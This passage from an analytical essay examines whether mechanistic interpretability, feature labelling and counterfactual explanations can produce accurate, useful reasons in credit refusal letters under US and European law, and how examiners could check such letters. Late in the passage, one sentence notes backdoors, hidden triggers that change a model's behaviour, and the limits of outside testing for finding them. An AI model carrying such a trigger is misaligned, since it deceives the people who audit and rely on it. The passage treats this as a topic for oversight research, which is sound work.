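4. A mechanistic explanation can establish them.

Premise 1 is the CFPB's comment. Premise 3 is also true, because the joint and cancelling networks compute the same scores in different steps.

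Premise 4 does not have enough support. Current tools leave much of a large network's computation unexplained, and the experiment with 159 placements shows that even a perfect result on an intervention test may not rule out all but one account. Tracing is much more promising for a small credit network, where researchers can examine every unit.

The argument fails at premise 2. The regulation's examples of factors are facts about the applicant. On a scorecard, each fact has its own step in the calculation, so the wording doesn't show that the drafters meant the steps rather than the facts. Reading "factors" as steps would require a lender to disclose a red car that never affected anyone's score.

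European law seems more favourable to premise 2, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". But the Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, and a lender can produce one by running the model on altered data, without tracing its internal computation.

Defenders of premise 2 would also have to accept that if only internal steps counted, and nobody could yet establish them reliably in large networks, no lender could write a lawful refusal letter for a decision based on such a network. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular forbade models whose reasons a lender could not establish, but it did not require those reasons to be internal steps.

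Tracing could still help lenders choose which changes to test, because they cannot test every altered application. Forty yes-or-no characteristics allow about 1.1 trillion applications, and a penalty that depends on three characteristics together is easy to miss when a lender changes only one or two at a time. Tracing could point to the hidden unit behind such a penalty. The lender could then change those three characteristics in the refused application and see whether the score moved.

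## Whether an applicant can understand the reason and act on it

A lender might find by tracing that an internal feature of its network raised an applicant's risk score by 4. A letter that cited the feature by its number would mean nothing to the applicant, so someone has to describe the feature in words, and that description can be wrong even if the tracing was right.

### Naming a feature

Large networks have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. It reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers then score the description by how well a model can use it alone to predict which passages activate the feature (a detection test) or how strongly they activate it (a simulation test).

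How well a feature's name fits depends partly on the examples used to choose it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better scores when the naming model was given passages from the feature's whole range of activity instead of only those that activated it most strongly. An applicant who narrowly misses a cutoff may activate a feature only weakly, so a name based on the strongest examples might not fit that applicant's case.

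Newer systems add more checks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes, tests and refines names for features. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model screens features and their names. It is told to reject features that respond to unrelated meanings and to be wary of vague names such as "terms" or "important words".

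An automatically generated name for a model's feature can fit the examples it was based on but fail on other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such names for features in Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. Karne chose features that responded both to an English sentence and to a reworded Russian version of it, and whose names described the content. These features failed to respond to a reworded English version 14.8% of the time in an early layer and 7.3% in a late layer. With the same content in Serbian, they failed 21.0% of the time in the early layer and 30.1% in the late layer.

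Serbian has two alphabets, and in the late layer the features missed 34.6% of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the same sentences in Latin letters. The features' names did not indicate this difference. If the same thing happened with loan files, a lender looking for a feature named "missed payments" would overlook some files that described a missed payment in unusual words.

Karne used 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, so the rates for credit files could be quite different. A more general feature may have responded where the named one did not. The test counted only misses, but a lender that prints a feature's name in a letter also needs to know how often the feature responds when the name does not apply.

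### Features with several meanings

Some features respond to several unrelated things, so a single name for them is misleading. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave each feature five descriptions. They collected 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activity, sorted them into five groups of similar passages, and had a language model describe each group. They found that one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, responded to quantities and periods of time, to personal experiences or opinions, and to the words "a" and "an", although an earlier label had suggested that it might have a single meaning.

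A description's score is roughly the probability that a text generated to match it activates the neuron more strongly than an unrelated text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance. As a check, descriptions taken from other neurons were also scored.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

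The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because picking the best of five descriptions raised even the wrong ones to 0.65. It also doesn't measure what a lender needs, because the description that fits a neuron best overall may not be the one that fits this applicant's file. The lender would have to work out which of the five meanings had activated the neuron. Sparse autoencoders should reduce the problem, since researchers designed them to separate meanings, but Kopf and colleagues note that many descriptions of autoencoder features still cover several concepts.

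The opposite problem arises when an autoencoder with more features splits a broad feature into narrower ones. Suppose a feature for missed payments adds 3 to an applicant's log-odds. A larger autoencoder might replace it with separate features for missed card, car loan and phone payments, each adding 1. If the lender ranks the features separately, all three fall below the recent inquiries, which add 2.5, and the letter no longer mentions missed payments. Lenders have the same difficulty with scorecards that measure late payment in several ways, but they choose a scorecard's characteristics themselves, whereas how far an autoencoder splits a feature depends on its size and training.

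### How a correct circuit can produce a wrong sentence

The toy credit network has a hidden unit that responds only to heavy credit use on a short file. Suppose a language model names this unit based on the files of past applicants who activated it. Most people with short files are young, so the model might reasonably suggest "young applicant". Patching would confirm that the unit added 4 to the score, but it wouldn't test the name. The lender could therefore identify the right circuit and still write "your age" in the letter. The applicant would wrongly believe that the lender had scored their age.

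A researcher could catch the mistake by changing the applicant's age while keeping the credit use and file length the same, because the unit's activity would not change. In a network with four yes-or-no inputs, the researcher could skip the naming model and read the unit's meaning from a table of all 16 possible applicants. Naming errors are therefore a much smaller problem for a small credit network than for a language model that reads whole files.

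Even a correct name may not help the applicant. Someone who has just changed banks could read "New borrower close to their limits" as an objection to new customers. Orgad and colleagues call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck, and they treat understandability as separate from faithfulness. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features, which a list of the pixels that mattered would not show.

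### What legal experts made of four explanations

Input attributions already use characteristics with familiar names, but they can be hard to understand too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of a credit refusal. They contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

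In the questionnaire, the experts acted as legal consultants at a bank. The bank's model, trained on German credit data, rejected any applicant whose risk score was 0.5 or higher. Each expert saw the global SHAP plot and two of the other three explanations.

| Explanation | What it showed | What experts found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (9 experts) | A plot of the characteristics that mattered most across all customers | It contained nothing about this customer. |
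| Local SHAP (8) | Plots of how each characteristic moved this customer's result | The plots were confusing, and the experts could not use them to check whether the decision was lawful. |
| DiCE (6) | A table of two similar cases that the model would approve | It was unclear how the tool had chosen the cases, and they gave little help in detecting discrimination. |
| LORE (4) | The rule behind the refusal and a rule that would lead to approval | It was unclear how other changes would affect the result. |

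The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee admitted to struggling despite having "read a paper or two". The experts wanted plain text alongside the plots, and some wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe how the model had reached it. Their answers changed little depending on whether the model had been right to classify the customer as high-risk.

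The experts had mixed views on DiCE, which gives counterfactual explanations. One thought it would let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought it would please customers by showing them how to improve, but saw no way to use it to assess discrimination. This is a reason for caution about the Court of Justice's suggestion that a counterfactual could make a decision intelligible enough, since CK needed the explanation to contest a decision.

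No loan applicants took part, and State and colleagues warn against generalising from so few experts. Still, if specialists in this area of law struggle with the unedited output of these tools, most bank customers probably would too. A mechanistic explanation would need at least as much editing as that output does.

### From a reason to a recommendation

An applicant who understands a reason may still not know what to do about it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations. Principal reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", tend to identify an applicant's most serious weaknesses. Counterfactual explanations are more precise. They identify the smallest change that would have led to approval, and might tell the applicant how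 much more income would have secured the loan.

Counterfactuals seem more useful, but they depend on assumptions that often fail. The recommended change may be impossible, at least in the time available. For example, an applicant can't add two years to a credit history by next month. Even a possible change may take so long that the applicant would do better to wait for something else to improve.

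Acting on a stated reason may also change other characteristics the model uses. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and be refused again. Someone who stayed and waited for a raise would improve on both, and might need a smaller raise than the letter said. Similarly, opening a new credit card lowers the share of available credit in use, but it also adds an inquiry and reduces the average age of the applicant's accounts.

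The advice may also be out of date by the time the applicant has followed it, because lenders retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. After a recession, however, this could oblige the lender to make loans it now expects to fail. A promise that expired after a few months would be easier to keep, but it would not help an applicant who needed a year to make the changes.

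Even finding the smallest change requires a judgement, because someone has to decide how much extra income equals another year in a job. Lenders usually base this scale on their own data. One lender might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another might equate it with $10,000, so they could give the same applicant different advice. A lender also has to choose which loan its advice is for. It could describe the change needed to get the loan that earns it the most interest, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

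A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by learning more about each applicant's job prospects, health and family plans. Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade applicants' privacy in order to help them make their own choices.

### How often a stated reason leads to approval

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a measure of whether an applicant can act on a reason. For each characteristic, they list every value that the applicant could feasibly change it to, along with any knock-on effects on other characteristics. The responsiveness score is the share of these changes that would lead to approval:

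> Responsiveness = feasible changes to the characteristic that lead to approval ÷ all feasible changes to it

In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would lead to approval, so having one scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

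They tested the idea on three public credit datasets. For each refused applicant, they took the four characteristics with the highest SHAP values, as a lender might for an adverse action notice, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. The table gives their results for XGBoost models, as percentages of refused applicants.

| | Home equity loans (5,842 people) | German credit data (1,000) | Kaggle credit data (120,268) |
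|---|---|---|---|
| No feasible change brings approval | 53.1% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Only several changes together bring approval | 21.6% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Changing one characteristic can be enough | 25.3% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| At least one SHAP reason can bring approval by itself | 17.7% | 0.9% | 56.7% |

Cheon and colleagues call the typical failure "reasons without recourse". The attribution method causes only part of it. For about 75% of refused applicants in the home equity data, no single reason could have helped, whatever method the lender used. Among the 25.3% whom one change could help, SHAP included a useful reason for about 70%. It did much worse on the German data, where applicants could change only 9 of the 36 characteristics. Leaving out the unchangeable ones raised the share of applicants with a useful reason from 0.9% to 32.7%, still less than half of those who could have had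 one.

These are best-case figures. The researchers ruled out changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger, but allowed changes that a particular person could not afford. They had also converted amounts into simpler categories. When they repeated the test on the Kaggle data with the actual amounts, they found that a useful reason could still mislead. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below about 50%. A letter that cited credit use would not have warned them that they could reduce it to 55% and still be rejected.

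Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approved by changing that characteristic alone only if they earned at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a relationship, or that anyone would allow it to. A lender can prevent it by restricting the model so that extra income never raises the predicted risk, much as the Wells Fargo researchers did for missed payments and inquiries.

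Cheon and colleagues suggest giving these explanations only to people whom a single change could help. For those with no route to approval, a lender could withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. This would avoid false hope, but American lenders could not use it in place of principal reasons, because ECOA entitles all refused applicants to those. Withholding explanations would also hide mistakes. A bankruptcy would have a responsiveness score of zero because an applicant can't undo it, but the letter needs to mention it if the credit bureau has recorded someone else's bankruptcy in the applicant's file.

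### The imaginary applicant and a cutoff of 6

The joint network puts Shanklin and colleagues' applicant 9.5 above someone with none of the four marks. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 6.

| What changes | New total | Decision | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy credit use | 5.5 | Approved | The applicant pays down the cards. |
| Short file | 5.5 | Approved | The applicant waits, perhaps for years. |
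| Late payment | 6.5 | Refused | The bureau corrects an error, or the record ages. |
| Inquiries | 7 | Refused | The bureau corrects an error, or the records age. |
| Late payment and inquiries | 4 | Approved | Both of the above |

A two-reason letter based on Shapley values names the late payment and the inquiries. If both records are correct, the applicant can only wait for them to age. The letter does not mention card balances, which would have been the easiest reason to act on, because paying down the cards could bring approval within weeks.

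Changing the cutoff changes the best advice for the applicant but not the Shapley values. With a cutoff of 7, correcting any one of the four facts would be enough. With a cutoff of 5, the applicant would need to change two, but paying down the cards and waiting for the file to lengthen would not be enough, because together they remove only 4, the same as either does alone. A lender that lowered its cutoff in a recession could therefore keep sending the same reasons even though what applicants had to do to be approved had changed.

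A lender that had traced the network could work out these routes to approval. But it could also run the model four more times, changing one fact about this applicant each time, to find which single changes lead to approval. Neither method shows whether the applicant has the money to pay down the cards.

### Does the duty require useful reasons?

A lender could object that the law requires it to give reasons, not advice. The CFPB's comments support this objection, because a letter that listed only facts the applicant could change could break the law by omitting a bankruptcy that caused the denial.

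Barocas and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that people deserve to know which factors dominated a decision about them, whether or not the information is useful. They warn that a counterfactual could hide the fact that a decision was based largely on race and leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been under their control. Replacing reasons with advice would therefore undermine the duty's purpose of deterring discrimination.

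The main reply is that Congress also wanted the reasons to educate applicants. Barocas and colleagues quote a Senate report on the information's expected "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Shanklin and colleagues argue that this purpose, along with the correction of errors, favours naming the facts that, if corrected, would most improve the application. The educational purpose counts against a letter that omits the card balances.

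But the Senate report's own examples limit this reply. They are a short residence in the area, a recent change of employment and an over-extended financial situation. Applicants can only wait for the first two to change, so Congress apparently thought it worth telling people the reason even when they could do little about it. The educational purpose therefore doesn't turn the duty to give reasons into a duty to offer recourse.

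This argument is more persuasive for choosing between reasons when the comments leave the choice open, as they do for the imaginary applicant. A letter that named heavy use on a short file, or listed all four facts, would be both accurate and useful. If the applicant can't change the true reason, the lender could add a separate sentence about what they can change, and the comments on reasons don't appear to forbid this.

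### Two meanings of "actionable"

In research on recourse, an explanation is actionable if it helps the person affected get a different result. Orgad and colleagues use the word more broadly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and they note the difference. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone with a goal outside interpretability to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That person is often a developer fixing a model or an auditor checking one. Orgad and colleagues judge the research by how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested that the action helps.

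A finding can be actionable for a model's developers but not for applicants, or the other way around. Suppose a bank traces its credit network and finds that the unit for new borrowers adds far more risk than their repayment records justify. If the bank retrains the model, the finding was actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense, but people already refused gain nothing unless the bank reconsiders their applications. Conversely, an applicant told to "bring your card balances below half of your limits" might get approved by doing so, even if the bank's developers learn nothing new about the model from that advice.

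The broader definition covers applicants, since Orgad and colleagues include end users among their audiences and think end users need a general rationale in human terms. They also want researchers to test explanations on the people who will use them, because earlier studies suggest that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. A circuit that helps a developer repair a credit model would therefore still need to be tested separately with applicants before a lender could assume that describing it in a letter would help them.

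## When reasons become boilerplate, and how to check them

A lender that sends thousands of refusal letters will reuse its wording, which is harmless as long as the wording still depends on the case. A stated reason becomes boilerplate when the lender would have used much the same wording to refuse the applicant on other grounds.

A reader usually can't tell from a single letter whether its stated reason is boilerplate, because that depends on what the lender would have written in a different case. GMAC's letter to Terry Fischl is an exception, since an employee admitted that "many things" could come under its one reason. Most stated reasons sound more definite. "Length of credit history" may be exactly why one applicant failed, but may also be what the lender's software prints for almost everyone.

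### When the same letter is right for everyone

Many applicants can get identical letters without the letters being boilerplate. In the joint network, heavy credit use on a short file adds 4 to the log-odds, a late payment adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. If the lender refuses anyone above 6, a late payment and inquiries are not enough for a refusal, because together they add only 5.5. Every refused applicant must therefore have both heavy use and a short file, so a letter citing that combination would be true for all of them.

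Suppose the lender then tightens its limit to 5, and so starts refusing people whose only marks are a late payment and inquiries. If its software keeps printing the old letter for them, the letter has become boilerplate.

The boilerplate in this example is also false. Other boilerplate is too vague to be false. For example, "your credit history" would be true of nearly anyone a credit model refuses. Regulation B excludes both kinds because it requires reasons to be accurate and specific.

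### Measuring boilerplate

The easiest check is to count the different letters a lender sends. A lender with 50 phrases that gives up to four reasons can choose from 251,175 combinations. If 100,000 refusals produced only a dozen of them, an examiner should ask why. But the count can mislead. The lender with the joint network and a limit of 6 would be right to send very few different letters, and a lender that picked phrases at random would send thousands of meaningless ones.

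Comparing the letters with the grounds for refusal is more informative. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 people and give one reason per letter. The table shows how many people each lender refused on each ground, and how many of those people received a letter citing a short credit history.

| Main ground for refusal | Lender A: refused | Lender A: letter cites short history | Lender B: refused | Lender B: letter cites short history |
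|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 800 | 800 | 300 | 240 |
| Late payments | 100 | 0 | 400 | 320 |
| High card balances | 100 | 0 | 300 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

Both lenders give the same reason to 80% of the people they refuse, so counting phrases would not distinguish them. Lender A's reason is true for everyone who receives it. Lender B gives the reason to 80% of the people refused on each ground, so receiving it does not change the 30% chance that a person was refused for a short history. The reason is wrong in 560 of the 800 letters in which lender B gives it.

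To fill in this table, someone must already know the main ground for each refusal, which may be what is in dispute. A swap test requires less prior knowledge. The tester copies a refused application, improves the characteristic that counted most against it, and worsens another until the score returns to its original value. The software should then produce a different letter, and the tester can repeat this on many files and report how often it does. The letter should stay the same when the tester runs the same file twice or changes something the model ignores. These two checks would expose a lender that picked phrases at random.

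The swap test works best where one characteristic clearly dominates. In closer cases, the tester must choose a method for deciding which one counted most, and the methods can disagree. Some altered files may also describe people unlike any real applicant, for whom the model's score means little.

### Why a mechanistic explanation could become boilerplate too

An account of the features and circuits behind a refusal might still become boilerplate, even though it would contain far more detail than a reason code. The best argument for this is in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which is about attribution methods and counterfactuals.

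They distinguish situations where both sides want the truth from those where their interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan knows the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest. It also has little to lose, because a bad explanation damages trust mainly between people who will keep dealing with each other, and a refused applicant may never come back.

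Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single correct explanation of a complicated model's decision, and that a company can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, model and reference data. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they used a boosted tree model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one characteristic to another.

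Explanation methods can also be gamed deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A lender could defend each of these choices as reasonable and still end up with the explanation that suited it best.

A reader also can't spot the problem by looking at the explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to classify breast tumours, with 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels, which was right only 36% of the time. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. The researchers compared them by eye, on one medical dataset, and an explanation of a useless model can still be faithful to that model. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a lender's letters by whether they look specific.

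The argument applies to mechanistic explanations with little change. A lender that traces its network chooses the tracing method, the case it patches from, the names of the features and how finely to divide them. If it splits a feature for missed payments into three narrower ones, the letter may no longer list missed payments. The applicant doesn't have the network's weights, so they cannot repeat the trace.

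The lender must also shorten the account to fit the letter. The lender with 50 phrases has only 251,175 possible letters. If its model used forty yes-or-no characteristics, there would be about 4.4 million possible applications for each letter. If its list has no phrase for heavy credit use by someone with a short credit history, the software will print "balances too high relative to credit limits" or "length of credit history", as it might have done without tracing. Scorecard letters also leave out detail and can still be good. The danger with tracing is that a lender can choose from hundreds of features and report the ones that lead to its usual phrases.

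### How much freedom the lender really has

The law removes some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues accept that ambiguity can let companies choose explanations that are hard to contest, but they argue that the setting can justify some choices over others. The American comments describe two averages for comparison and require the lender to include every principal reason. Bordt and colleagues wrote about European law three years before the Court of Justice explained what the GDPR requires.

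They are also overstated if read to mean that no explanation can be shown to be wrong. "Your late payment raised your risk score by 3, compared with an applicant who had none" is either true or false of a given model. Bordt and colleagues grant that an examiner can test whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but think the examiner can't tell which of several consistent explanations is correct. The consistency test may be enough to catch boilerplate. It would expose lender B's 560 wrong letters without anyone having to decide what the ideal letter would have said.

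Other tests of explanation methods have had mixed results. In FinRegLab's trials of commercial tools, the better ones gave largely similar results once the researchers merged related characteristics, so a lender restricted to good tools would have less room to choose than Bordt and colleagues suggest. But in Thackshanaramana's comparison, models that made the same predictions often ranked the characteristics very differently, which supports Bordt and colleagues. A regulator could require lenders to commit to a method, reference profile, groups and phrases before refusing anyone. That would remove much of their freedom to choose, but they would still decide which model to build.

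### Evidence for the people who check the letter

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly if they can query it. This makes sense for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it is less suited to the duty to give reasons, because the law regulates the letter stating those reasons and somebody has to check whether the letter is true.

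Mechanistic evidence may be more useful for this check than as material for the letter. Its readers would be a bank's validators (the staff who test its models), government examiners and court-appointed experts. They can work with hidden units and patches directly, so nobody would have to translate these for a consumer. Orgad and colleagues list the expertise these methods require among the main barriers to using them. A bank or regulator can hire people with that expertise, but few applicants could.

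Consider the imaginary applicant again, with a total of 9.5 from the joint network and a letter citing the late payment and the inquiries. The reference profile has none of the four marks. A validator could check the letter as follows:

1. Retrieve the application, the exact version of the model, the reference profile and the list of phrases, and confirm that they reproduce the score and the letter.
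2. Replace the applicant's payment record and inquiries with those of the reference profile. The total falls by 5.5, so both stated reasons are true.
3. Look for the source of the remaining 4 by patching each hidden unit with its value from the reference profile. One unit accounts for all of it, which is more than either stated reason.
4. Vary the inputs to find out what that unit responds to. It switches off if either the heavy credit use or the short file goes.
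5. Compare methods. Shapley's formula gives the two facts 2 each, while correcting them one at a time lowers the total by 4 each time. The gap confirms that they count jointly.

The stated reasons are true but may be incomplete. Whether the omission breaks the law depends on whether the pair counts as one factor, and no test can settle that. The validator has still found a question that nobody would have noticed from the letter alone, and can propose a new phrase for the combination.

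The validator could find the combination in a network this small by changing only the inputs, but such tests might miss it in a much larger one. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and question whether testing from the outside could rule them out. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of activity inside Claude during a 2025 safety audit as a precedent for using internal evidence. Karvonen and Marks's edits to hiring models suggest that such evidence could also help an examiner who suspects that a model has inferred an applicant's race.

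Patching can mislead a validator who relies on it alone. In the cancelling network, the patches in step 3 would identify only heavy credit use, because the unit that depends on file length is inactive for both the applicant and the reference profile. Rerunning the model with a longer file would reveal the omission. Validators therefore need to run inside and outside tests together, and a patching test that finds no omission is weak evidence that the letter is complete.

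A court usually has to judge one letter, perhaps years after the lender sent it. By then the lender may have retrained its model, and the new version may produce different reasons for the same application. If the lender kept only the score and the letter, both sides would find it hard to show whether the stated reasons were true. The lender therefore has to keep everything in step 1. In Europe, a court or data protection authority can also examine material that the lender claims as a trade secret.

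Checking a sample is much cheaper than tracing every refusal. If 5% of a lender's letters are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong letter. At the earlier estimate of $300 per refusal for a language model, tracing 60 would cost $18,000, compared with $30 million for all 100,000. If only one graph in four were informative, the examiner might need to trace 240 refusals to get 60 informative graphs, at a cost of $72,000. The refusals with informative graphs might not be typical, so the examiner would still need outside tests for the rest.

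It also matters who runs the checks. A validator employed by the lender has some of the same incentives as the person who wrote the letter. Bordt and colleagues insist that the examiner, not the company, should design and carry out the tests. They also warn that fully examining a system built by a large team may take more staff than an examiner has. The lender could keep the records and run the routine tests, while the examiner picks the sample and repeats some of the work.

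### What American bank regulators ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The joint text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to take actions by itself), so it would cover boosted trees and an ordinary neural network for credit decisions.

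Parts of the guidance would suit the checks described above. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, it says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Patching and Shapley values could both count as interpretability measures, but the guidance requires neither. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, data and performance, even if the seller withholds the code.

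But the guidance is about risks to the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not mention adverse action notices. A bank could thoroughly validate its model's predictions of default without ever testing the reasons in its notices, although a cautious bank might count the cost of a lawsuit over inaccurate reasons as a financial consequence. The guidance is also voluntary. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act on violations of the law, which would include violations of ECOA.

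The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

On 4 November, the OCC issued its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI through a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is essentially the agency's new term for AI, taken from a September executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the covered uses but says that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. So a language model that read loan files would fall mainly under the November framework, and an ordinary credit network under the April guidance.

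The OCC's framework has sixteen components in six groups. The group most relevant to refusal letters, assurance, covers testing, documentation, outside suppliers and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of many factors a bank could consider when classifying a use of AI by risk. The OCC also acknowledges that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but the bank's legal duties stay the same.

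Like the April guidance, the framework sets no enforceable standards, but it may still influence banks, which typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. Examiners also have regular chances to ask about the letters, since the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination and press banks on its use in lending, though mostly to gather facts (Tolomia, 2026, citing Reuters). The CFPB's examinations of car lenders found that lenders had not validated how they chose their reasons, which suggests that asking directly about the letters can uncover problems.

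Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework does not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already entitles refused applicants to reasons, so the audits would probably change more than the guaranteed explanations would.

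### Requiring models simple enough to read

A regulator could avoid much of this checking by requiring lenders to use models that people can read directly, such as scorecards. Bordt and colleagues saw this as the only option if European law turned out to demand a strong form of explanation. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

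Lenders can send boilerplate even when their model is readable. A lender that measures every scorecard applicant against the maximum points will send many of them the same letter, and GMAC wrote an uninformative reason without using a model. But anyone with the points table can quickly work out what a scorecard letter should have contained. Checking letters based on a large neural network takes specialists, and even they may not reach a firm answer.

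The main objection is that simple models may predict less accurately. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues' logistic regression was right 74% of the time and their boosted trees 76%. This gap is small, and the dataset covers only 1,000 people. Even if they had tested the models on all of them, chance alone would typically move each figure by about 1.4 percentage points.

A gap of two points, if real, would still matter, because a lender deciding 100,000 applications would make 2,000 more mistakes, including some refusals of people who would have repaid. The gap could be wider for lenders with richer data than the German dataset's 20 characteristics. Accuracy also weights a bad loan and a wrongly refused applicant equally, though few lenders would consider them equally costly. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for or against requiring simple models.

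A scorecard can also include combinations if its designers know which ones to add. The joint network is equivalent to a scorecard with three lines:

| Characteristic | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Heavy credit use on a short file | 4 |
| Late payment | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 |

This scorecard gives all 16 possible applicants the same scores as the network does, so the lender would lose no accuracy by switching to it. The combination would have its own line and phrase, and would come first in the imaginary applicant's letter.

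Tracing could help a lender build such a scorecard. The lender would train a neural network, trace it to find the combinations that matter, add them to the scorecard, and use only the scorecard to decide applications. A mistake in the tracing might make the scorecard less accurate, but it could not make the letters false, because the letters would describe the scorecard. The approach would fail if the network's advantage came from thousands of small interactions, because a scorecard with all of them would be too long to read. A bank can check for this by comparing the two models on its own past loans, which is a form of the benchmarking the April guidance mentions.
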